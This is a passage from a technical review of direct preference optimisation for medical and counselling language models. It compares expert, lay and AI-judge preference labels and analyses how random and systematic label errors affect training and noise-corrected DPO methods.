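Zhang and colleagues relied on written criteria for most of their work, and paid therapists only to check the result. They worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good reply to a counselling client. Four are basic: a reply should be empathetic, relevant to the client, clear and free of harmful content. The other three come from counselling theory. A reply should also help clients explore their own thoughts, support their confidence in making decisions, and suit the stage of change they have reached.

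The researchers collected 26,483 client messages and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 20, reply to each as a psychotherapist. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. The data set, PsyCoPref, has about 36,000 pairs. The study was published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026.

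The therapists checked 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 92% of them and the other on 85%, while the therapists agreed with each other on 87%. GPT-4o therefore matched the therapists about as well as they matched each other. However, the one-point rule had already removed pairs whose replies were similar in quality, and agreement would probably be lower on those.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how often various reward models picked the reply that GPT-4o had scored higher.

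| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on PsyCoPref test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | General | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | General | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward, 70 billion | General | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HelpSteer2 (general) | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | PsyCoPref | 98.1 |

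The counselling pairs clearly helped, and the comparison between the 3-billion-parameter models is fair because they share a starting point. Adding PsyCoPref didn't harm general ability, as the score on RewardBench rose from 83.6 to 86.1. But the "correct" answers in the counselling test are GPT-4o's labels, which the therapists matched only 88.5% of the time in their sample. A reward model that matches those labels 98% of the time has probably learned GPT-4o's way of applying the principles, including in cases where a therapist would have disagreed. The large general-purpose Nemotron model matched GPT-4o's labels about as often as the therapists did.

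The researchers then trained assistants with ordinary DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs. They also tried an iterative version, in which the model generated eight new replies to each message, a PsyCoPref reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO continued on these on-policy pairs. The table gives the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o.

| Version | Win rate, any length (%) | Win rate, similar length (%) |
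|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3 | 18.5 |
| DPO on PsyCoPref | 72.9 | 49.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0 | 77.0 |

GPT-4o judged the replies, wrote the ones used for comparison, and had scored the training data, so a model that had only learned GPT-4o's preferences would do well. The therapists' judgements are therefore more convincing. The therapists compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the iteratively trained model overall, with and without the length limit. GPT-4o's judgements matched theirs in 82.5% of cases.

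Reply length explains much of ordinary DPO's success against GPT-4o. When replies were of similar length, ordinary DPO only matched GPT-4o, while the iterative version kept most of its lead. Both versions started from the same expert principles, so the difference between them comes from the training procedure rather than additional expertise.

None of the study's seven principles, as the researchers summarise them, is about recognising when a client needs a medical assessment. In one example, a client describes months of growing paranoia, including a fear that family members want to kill them, and suspects something worse than anxiety. The trained model's reply is warm and asks good questions, and the researchers rate it above GPT-4o's, but neither reply suggests an assessment. Zhang and colleagues say a therapist should review the model's replies before any client sees them.

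### 250 pairs from live conversations

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on experts' choices, but used very few. Eeyore is an 8-billion-parameter model that plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. The researchers first applied SFT on 3,042 conversations, then generated 1,933 preference pairs automatically. In each pair, the preferred answer followed a client's psychological profile, and the rejected answer followed a copy of the profile with 30% of its details altered, for example with a severe symptom changed to a mild one.

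After DPO on these pairs, ten mental health professionals talked to the model. At each turn it offered two replies, and the professional judged which was closer to how a real depressed person with that profile would speak. Across 317 judgements, the professionals clearly preferred one reply in 82.0%, considered the two equally good in 16.1% and equally bad in 1.9%. The researchers dropped low-confidence judgements and used the remaining 250 for a second round of DPO.

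Liu and colleagues didn't test the model without the second round of DPO, so its contribution is unknown. They explain that expert evaluation was expensive and that automatic evaluation couldn't detect subtle differences. Fifteen experts rated the finished model above two GPT-4o-based simulators on all five measures, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. That result reflects the combined effect of SFT and both rounds of DPO. An automated interviewer gave the three systems almost identical scores for portraying symptom severity: 4.29, 4.28 and 4.22 out of 5.

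The experts may have contributed more before the ranking began. Ten of them tried an early version of the model for $15 an hour, a quarter of what Zhang and colleagues paid. On their advice, the researchers removed ambiguous items from the client profiles and added items such as the severity of suicidal thoughts. They then rebuilt the SFT data around the new profiles, so the advice affected thousands of examples rather than 250.

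### Clinical tasks with a right answer

Savage and colleagues measured the effect of DPO separately from that of SFT. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four kinds of clinical task, first with SFT and then with DPO. Each data set had at most 6,000 examples, which they thought a single hospital could realistically collect.

| Task and measure | Source of the preferred answer | Llama 3: before, SFT, DPO | Mistral: before, SFT, DPO |
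|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | Physicians | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answering exam questions (% correct) | Exam key | 7, 28, 36 | 22, 33, 40 |
| Summarising hospital notes (1 to 5) | GPT-4 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message (F1) | One physician | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | One physician | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

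F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Mistral's second score on choosing who answers is 0.52 in the paper's abstract and 0.58 in its results section. DPO gave a statistically significant improvement over SFT on exam questions, summaries and the choice of who should answer. It helped only Llama 3 on urgency and neither model on urinary infections.

Savage and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that SFT strengthens simple word associations, which are enough to recognise an infection from a clear rule, while DPO lets a model learn subtler patterns. A simpler explanation for the urinary infection results is that SFT had already brought both models to scores of 0.97 or higher, leaving DPO almost nothing to improve.

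The gains from DPO are also weak evidence of the value of physicians' preferences, because SFT and DPO used the same questions and preferred answers. When the physician marked a message as urgent, "not urgent" automatically became the rejected answer, so the pair contained no more medical knowledge than the SFT example. Llama 3's score still rose from 0.79 to 0.91, which must have come from the way DPO uses a physician's decision or from the additional training. No physician labelled the summaries. GPT-4 wrote the preferred ones, Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the models may mainly have learned to write more like GPT-4.

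DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT. On one processor, a thousand training steps on the summaries took 160 minutes with DPO and 50 with SFT. Even so, the computing is cheap compared with a physician's time.

An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a fifth task on which neither SFT nor DPO worked. The models had to use three laboratory values to work out why a patient's sodium was low, in cases that were otherwise identically worded. Llama 3 scored 0.18 before training, 0.18 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO, a difference well within chance, while Mistral fell from 0.18 to 0.16. Seven hundred correctly labelled training examples were evidently not enough to teach either model to interpret the values.

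Some fields have no preference pairs of their own. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter assistant for diagnosing car faults. The team used general preference pairs from a set called UltraFeedback and left building an automotive set to future work. DPO raised the assistant's accuracy on 876 multiple-choice questions from 44.41% to 45.32%, or eight more correct answers. The DPO training took 144 GPU-hours, three times as long as SFT. Automotive pairs might have done better, but these questions mostly test knowledge, which preference training is poorly suited to teaching.

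### Whose preference counts

One physician, who was also an author of the clinical study, sorted all the patient messages, so the models learned a single physician's idea of what is urgent. This may be an advantage. Savage and colleagues argue that every health system has its own habits of practice and documentation, which a model will have to learn. A clinic that trains an assistant on its own physicians' decisions gets one that fits that clinic but may not fit others.

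In counselling, the client's wishes matter too, and they can differ from a clinician's priorities. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder within the previous two years. Of these, 62.7% put empathy first among five qualities of a therapist. The researchers added safety, which wasn't one of the five, because clinical practice requires it.

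The researchers turned the surveyed patients' questionnaires into personas, each with a background, a diagnosis and a list of preferences, and had GPT-5 play them. The questions were posts from mental health forums on Reddit, and Mistral-7B, the model to be trained, wrote five answers to each one. Fifty personas then ranked the answers on each quality, and the best and worst formed a pair. The patients didn't label any answers themselves, and nobody with clinical training ranked the answers for safety.

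| Training method | Empathy win rate (%) | Safety win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6 | 47.8 |
| DPO on empathy with a safety term | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| DPO on both qualities jointly | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Merging separately trained models | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| SFT on empathy | 20.9 | 44.8 |

The empathy-only model's 47.8% for safety is its average win rate against the other models in the study, with GPT-5's personas as judges. It gave the safer answer in slightly under half of its comparisons, which doesn't mean that more than half of its answers were dangerous. It still ranked above GPT-4o and the untrained Mistral model on safety. By this measure, optimising for empathy alone didn't make the model less safe than before, but it missed much of the available improvement.

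The safety term works by changing how hard each pair pushes on the model. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on empathy and $s(y)$ the score that a separate reward model gives an answer for safety. The margin in the DPO loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\beta\,m(y_w)-\beta\,m(y_l)-(1-\alpha)\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

At the start of training, both movements are zero. Suppose empathy and safety are weighted equally and the more empathetic answer is 2 points less safe. The margin is then 2, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12. If the more empathetic answer is 2 points safer, the margin is −2 and the gradient weight is about 0.88. A pair in which empathy and safety agree therefore gets about seven times the gradient weight of one in which they conflict. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

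Safety declined again when the researchers added more qualities. A model trained on all five of the patients' qualities plus safety won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, but only 52.3% on safety. The untrained model won 46.8% on safety, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model trained on general rules of good conversation won only 56.9% on overall preference. This is some evidence that therapy-specific criteria help, but the instructions for the personas acting as judges included the same therapeutic qualities.

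### How often experts agree

The physicians who graded exam answers for Savage and colleagues agreed with each other 97.2% of the time. They had an answer key, so this is hardly surprising. The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref agreed on 87% of pairs without one. Two people choosing at random between two answers would already agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

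$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With $p_e = 0.5$, the therapists' 87% becomes 0.74.

Agreement was far lower among the clinicians who evaluated the model trained on five qualities plus safety. They compared its answers with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie. They favoured the trained model on every quality, but kappa was only 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Kappa can overstate disagreement when most verdicts go the same way, as they did here, because chance agreement is then high. With ties left out, an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on safety and 65.5% on overall preference. A team that hires one clinician to rank counselling answers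 would therefore get many labels that another clinician would reverse, even if both were careful.

At the other extreme, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The researchers credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also the way they processed the labels. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.

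If five people gave −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, for example, the researchers would keep the last three ratings and discard the two that strongly favoured the first answer. The pair would then enter the data set as a fairly clear win for the second answer. The researchers also dropped pairs on which the closest three ratings were far apart. This may well produce cleaner training data, but the kappa of 0.89 was calculated only on the ratings that remained, so it doesn't show how often qualified people agree before filtering.

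The training annotators get from the company that supplies them may also affect their ratings. One company recruited all the annotators for the general, science and programming pairs, and they mostly expressed clear preferences. Annotators from the other company, who rated the multilingual pairs, often called one answer only slightly better. The researchers suspect that the first company had taught its annotators to be decisive, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

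### Experts, lay raters and AI judges

HelpSteer3 used separate pools of specialists to annotate its data. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, programming annotators needed experience as software engineers, and all of them could search the internet but not use a language model. Reward models trained on the dataset scored highest on two benchmarks when it was released, but this doesn't show that specialists rank better than other people, because each pool rated different questions.

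A reward model trained only on the engineers' ratings of programming pairs did worse on coding than models trained only on general or science pairs. It got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding comparisons right, compared with 59.5% for the general pairs and 66.7% for the science pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their guidelines and the test. They had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark measures only correctness. The engineers may have done what an employer would want from a code reviewer. What the model learned from them depended as much on their instructions as on their experience.

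According to Gehrmann, existing reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. He also says that raters with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire. Lay raters can still be good enough for a coarse question, such as which model is better. When Beikzadeh and colleagues repeated their clinicians' comparison with paid members of the public, the same model won.

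It is less clear whether experts still rank answers better than a strong AI judge. In the psychotherapy study, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of clinicians on safety 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an individual clinician. On overall preference, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for an individual clinician, but it chose the trained model in every case. A judge that always chose the trained model without reading the answers would also have scored 70.3%, so the result is no evidence that GPT-5 can tell a good answer from a bad one. Stronger models released since then may have closed the gap on safety.

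AI judges also agree with one another more than they agree with people. Gehrmann had several language models decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, which suggests that the two models relied on similar features. Yet an older model trained on human judgements for this task predicted the human verdicts better, with a correlation of 0.59 against at most 0.50 for the language models, so the human labels evidently contained information that the general-purpose judges missed. Some projects, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), combine human and AI curation at scale to try to get the benefits of both.

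MultiPref, a data set with 227 annotators, would allow a controlled comparison, since workers of differing expertise gave four labels to each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead used it to test whether the time people take to choose indicates how strongly they prefer an answer. Response time was not a useful signal in this data.

Users are another possible source of expertise. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that they often know their own field better than hired annotators do, and proposes a way to find the careful ones. Users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and only labels from those who favour the stronger model more often go into training, because these users are probably paying attention. This could work well for a programming assistant, whose users can run the code, but a patient who asks about a dose usually has no comparable way to check the answer.

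## What wrong preference labels do to training

A patient who can't check a dose may pick between two answers at random. *Users as Annotators* describes such guessing with an attentiveness level between 0 and 1. At 1, a user's choices follow the true preferences, and at 0 they are random. A user at 0.6 effectively chooses at random on 40% of the pairs. Half of those choices are right by chance, so about 20% of the user's labels are wrong.

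Random labelling errors fall on pairs regardless of what the answers contain, while systematic errors favour one kind of answer over another. Forum votes contain both, because some visitors vote carelessly and early answers have more time to collect votes. The two can produce the same number of wrong labels but have very different effects on training.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that a competent judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and let the flip rate $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the recorded label reverses the judge's choice. The label can favour answer 1 in two ways. Either the judge preferred answer 1 and the label is right, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, or the judge preferred answer 2 and the label is wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. Together they give

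$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the labels favour answer 1 in 74% of cases instead of 90%.

Over many similar pairs, the average DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the observed share, $\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$. Correct labels would give a margin of 2.20, while the noisy ones give 1.05. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two answers move apart by about 10 instead of 22. The model still learns to favour answer 1, but only about half as strongly. As the right-hand side of the equation shows, noise doesn't change which answer the model favours as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, because $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. A single wrong label can have a large effect on the model, but random errors have no consistent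 direction, so the correct labels outweigh them.

Wrong labels weaken the clearest preferences most. At a flip rate of 20%, the log-odds of a preference that 60% of judges share fall from 0.41 to 0.24, a loss of about 40%. If 99.9% of physicians would reject a tenfold overdose, the log-odds of that preference fall from 6.91 to 1.38, a loss of 80%.

More data can make up for random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that, for a simplified model trained with a suitable correction, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most on the order of

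$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. To keep this limit constant as the flip rate rises, the number of pairs must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The last column of the table gives that factor.

| Flip rate | Observed preference when $p = 0.9$ | Log-odds | Pairs needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
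| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO and several related methods. The amount of data needed rises steeply when the flip rate is high or when preferred and rejected answers are hard to tell apart.

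By this rough guide, 300,000 forum pairs with 30% random errors are worth about 48,000 correct ones. Even with 40% errors they are worth 12,000, more than the few thousand pairs that the medical assistant team could buy from physicians. If forum errors were random, wrong labels alone would be a poor reason to pay for experts. However, the calculation assumes that the model learns general patterns, and a large network can also memorise individual pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that networks learn the general patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. Training for too long on the same noisy pairs could therefore undo some of the benefit.

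### Systematic errors change what the model learns

Suppose that thorough answers take longer to write and so appear later, and that experts would prefer the later answer in 70% of pairs. Voters favour whatever came first. When the later answer is better, they still put the earlier one ahead 40% of the time. When the earlier answer is better, they get it wrong only 5% of the time. The later answer then wins the vote in

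$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.435$$

of the pairs, so the labels now favour the quick answers. Overall, 29.5% of the labels are wrong. The same share of random errors would have left the later answer winning 58.2% of the time, which is still the right direction.

More votes only make the model more confident in the wrong preference. The observed share stays around 43.5% whether there are 1,000 pairs or 100,000, while its standard error falls from about 1.6 percentage points to about 0.16.

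DPO doesn't use posting times, so a vote bias towards early answers can mislead the model only if early and late answers differ in their text. In the example, they differ in thoroughness. If the text did not differ at all, the bias would act as random noise and only weaken the training signal. The damage from a vote bias therefore depends on how strongly it correlates with features of the text, such as length or tone.

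In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. They represented each comparison as a list of numbers and the true preference as a direction in the same space, so they could measure the angle between the direction DPO learned and the true one. They concentrated the wrong labels on comparisons that scored high on a feature unrelated to quality. When the features had a skewed distribution, the angle was about 9 degrees with correct labels, and rose to 16, 24, 37 and 58 degrees with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels. When the features followed a symmetrical bell curve, the same kind of bias left the learned direction intact.

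Luo and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which the voters consistently follow a different standard from the true one. Wherever the two standards conflict, the labels reflect the voters' standard, and DPO trains the model towards it. Methods that look for labels that differ from the trained model's predictions can't fix this, because by then the model predicts the wrong labels.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

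If the errors are random and the flip rate is known, one can correct the loss itself. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

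On average, the subtraction removes what the wrong labels contribute to the loss. Suppose the true order of a pair has a loss of 0.554, the reverse order has a loss of 0.854, and 20% of labels are flipped. The corrected loss is then 0.454 if the recorded label is right and 0.954 if it is wrong. Since the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times 0.454 + 0.2 \times 0.954 = 0.554$, the same as the loss for the correct label.

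The correction makes training less stable. At a flip rate of 20%, it multiplies the recorded loss by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss with the two answers swapped. At 45%, the multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5, so small chance variations in the data have large effects on training. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula could do better because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better.

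The correction also needs the flip rate, which can't be determined from the labels alone. *Users as Annotators* gives an example with two groups of users comparing answers from a stronger and a weaker model. In one group, everyone is fully attentive and the stronger model's answer is better 60% of the time. In the other, the stronger model's answer is always better but attentiveness is 0.2. Both groups choose the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. The medical team could instead have physicians re-rank a sample of forum pairs. If they reversed 50 labels out of 200, the estimate would be 25%, give or take about 6 points.

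An older remedy, conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 technical note, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w).$$

Conservative DPO stops the model from becoming too confident about any one pair, which may prevent it from memorising wrong labels. But it doesn't restore the lost signal. In the example with $p = 0.9$ and a flip rate of 20%, wrong labels reduce the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.05, and conservative DPO reduces them further, to 0.59.

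### Experiments with random flips

A widely quoted figure comes from an early systematic study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the correct preferences, so the researchers could add a known share of errors. They then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's outputs with those of the model from before DPO.

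Their abstract says that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and Xu and colleagues repeat the figure without qualification. That figure applies only when more than 40% of the labels are flipped, where each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than 10. With 45% wrong labels, DPO still improved the model slightly, but with 50% it made the model worse. Raising $\beta$ to make training more cautious generally did not help.

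Gao and colleagues tried three types of label noise and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate. One type flipped labels at random, and the other two made errors more likely when the answers were close in quality. None of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the finding doesn't extend to systematic errors.

Luo and colleagues tested newer remedies in October 2026. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, after randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 questions with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the wrong labels did no net harm.

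| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Posterior label correction | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The noise-corrected and conservative versions of DPO both used the true flip rate. The noise-corrected version recovered part of the lost performance, but conservative DPO did worse than DPO with no remedy. This would be expected if conservative DPO further weakens a signal that the wrong labels have already weakened.

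The two methods at the bottom of the table estimate label error separately for each pair. Reliability-weighted DPO gives every pair a weight $w$ and sets the probability of the recorded label to $w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's confident predictions. Posterior label correction, from *PLC-DPO* (2026), instead estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

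Neither method did worse as the share of wrong labels grew. The apparent rise to 55.1 at 30% isn't evidence that errors help, because the three training runs behind that figure varied widely. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage may not come from correcting flipped labels, although UltraFeedback probably contains wrong labels of its own.

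Reliability-weighted DPO and posterior label correction weren't very good at finding the wrong labels. Reliability-weighted DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. Flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of the changes made by posterior label correction, yet its win rates were just as high as those of reliability-weighted DPO. Conservative DPO also spreads its correction evenly and did far worse, so the even spread can't explain the high win rates, and the experiment doesn't show what does.

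No such method can always tell an error from an honest choice. If a judge would prefer answer 1 with a probability of 90%, a label favouring answer 2 could be a flipped label or one of the 10% of honest choices for answer 2. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true probability would misclassify 10% of such labels, assuming that flipped and correct labels were equally common. For a 60% preference, the figure is 40%. With one label per pair, errors on close calls are almost impossible to detect.

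### Experiments where the errors follow a pattern

Xu and colleagues made the labelling errors depend on the example. They used a simple statistical model with random settings to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording was. They then reversed the label on every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the settings until they had reversed the share of labels they wanted. Pairs with similar features therefore tended to be mislabelled together.

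The paper's remedy, flipping-aware DPO, replaces the single flip rate with a separate estimate for each pair. It learns these estimates during training by alternating between updating the language model and updating a small model that predicts flips. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model ranked the two answers correctly in correctly labelled UltraFeedback test pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

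| Pairs flipped | Ordinary DPO | Noise-corrected DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

Noise-corrected DPO, which adjusts for random flips, did slightly better than ordinary DPO when few labels were flipped, but worse when 40% were. Results at 40% were similar for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with ordinary DPO ordering 65.0% of the pairs correctly, noise-corrected DPO 64.0% and flipping-aware DPO 78.9%.

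The test favoured flipping-aware DPO because the researchers generated the label errors with the same kind of statistical model that the method uses to predict them. In these runs they gave the method only the length features, to imitate incomplete knowledge, but real voters may not follow that kind of model at all.

The damage also depended on the data. On HH_Golden, where preferred and rejected answers differ much more clearly, flipping the labels on only 10% of the pairs cut ordinary DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 87.0% to 34.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that models overfit to wrong labels more easily when preferred and rejected answers come from distinct sources. That would be a risk for any team that pairs physicians' answers with a model's own. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% at a flip rate of 20% but was back at 64.4% at 40%. At 40%, the model ordered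 test pairs hardly better than chance, so ranking accuracy is an unreliable guide to the answers a model writes.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the number of wrong labels fixed and changing only which pairs had them. They took 160,000 pairs from the Stanford set of Reddit votes and reversed 30% of the labels, either at random or concentrated on the pairs whose answers differed most. They then measured how far the resulting model's choices had moved from those of a model trained on the original votes. A distance of 0 means that the two models behave identically.

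| Where the wrong labels fell | Ordinary DPO | Noise-corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Concentrated on the most different pairs | 0.155 | 0.304 |

Concentrating the errors in one group nearly quadrupled the damage to ordinary DPO. The correction removed about three quarters of the damage from random errors but doubled the damage from concentrated ones. It assumes that every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, but in the concentrated case all the labels in one group were wrong and the rest were right. Because the correction increases the influence of recorded labels, it made that group's wrong labels affect training more.

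Yang and colleagues used a very small model that learned 384 weights on fixed numerical summaries of the texts, so their exact figures won't apply to a full language model. But the simulation by Luo and colleagues gave a similar result. When label errors depended on an irrelevant feature, the corrected loss and ordinary DPO learned preferences at practically the same angles from the true ones, up to 58 degrees. The corrected loss did bring the overall strength of the learned preferences closer to the right value.

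### How closely artificial flips resemble forum errors

Researchers usually create label noise by swapping the two answers in each pair with a preset probability and changing nothing else, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does. This allows a fair comparison, since every method can train on the same wrong labels. But the artificial errors are added to real ones that nobody has counted. The same study used three language models to check its small reference set and reversed the labels that all three marked as wrong.

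Gao and colleagues collected disagreement rates measured in earlier work. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences differed from the reference judgements. For AI judges, the figure was 15 to 34% on the same questions and about 28 to 30% on Anthropic's conversations. Reward models' preferences differed from the labels on 26.3% of pairs in Stanford's set of Reddit votes and on about 35% of pairs from WebGPT, a question-answering project.

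The Reddit figure measures how often a reward model and the voters disagreed, not the share of votes that were wrong, because the reward model may have been wrong in many of those cases. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate $e$, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, so a disagreement rate of 26% would correspond to an error rate of about 15% for each. By the same formula, the two psychotherapists who disagreed on 13% of counselling pairs would each have been wrong about 7% of the time.

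Disagreement is also a poor measure of systematic errors. Two voters who both prefer the first answer they see will agree, and a reward model trained on their votes will agree with them. None of the figures Gao and colleagues collected measures how often specialists would reverse a forum's ranking, which is what the medical team would need to know.

Some forum errors behave much like artificial flips. A stray downvote soon after posting has little to do with an answer's content, and a lead of 12 votes to 11 could easily have gone the other way. Errors from narrow leads mostly affect close calls, where a wrong label does little harm. Random flipping does more harm in this respect, because it is as likely to reverse a lead of 400 votes to 2 as a narrow one.

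Random flips are also too mild because they don't favour length, humour or agreement with the community. They also don't reproduce cases where a good answer got few votes because hardly anyone saw it. Experiments with random flips can therefore estimate the harm from careless voting, but they probably understate the harm from a shared bias. Labels from a single physician can also share a bias.

Having physicians re-rank a sample of forum pairs would be more useful if the team also recorded which kinds of answers were involved when physicians reversed the forum vote. If physicians reversed votes equally often for long and short answers, and for early and late ones, the errors would be close to random and more forum data would help. If most reversals were cases where voters had preferred a short, confident reply to a careful one, more of the same votes would only reinforce that preference in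 the model.

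## Whether the preferred answer must be good, or only better

Even if physicians re-rank every forum pair correctly, the preferred answer may still be poor. Forum users wrote both answers, often years ago, and a current model may write something better than either. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether a model can learn anything useful from such pairs through DPO. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines the result. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, conclude that a quality gap (the "delta") between two weak answers can be enough to improve a model. Both groups ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented assistant with SFT but no preference training, which makes the disagreement easier to examine.

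### The model that DPO aims for

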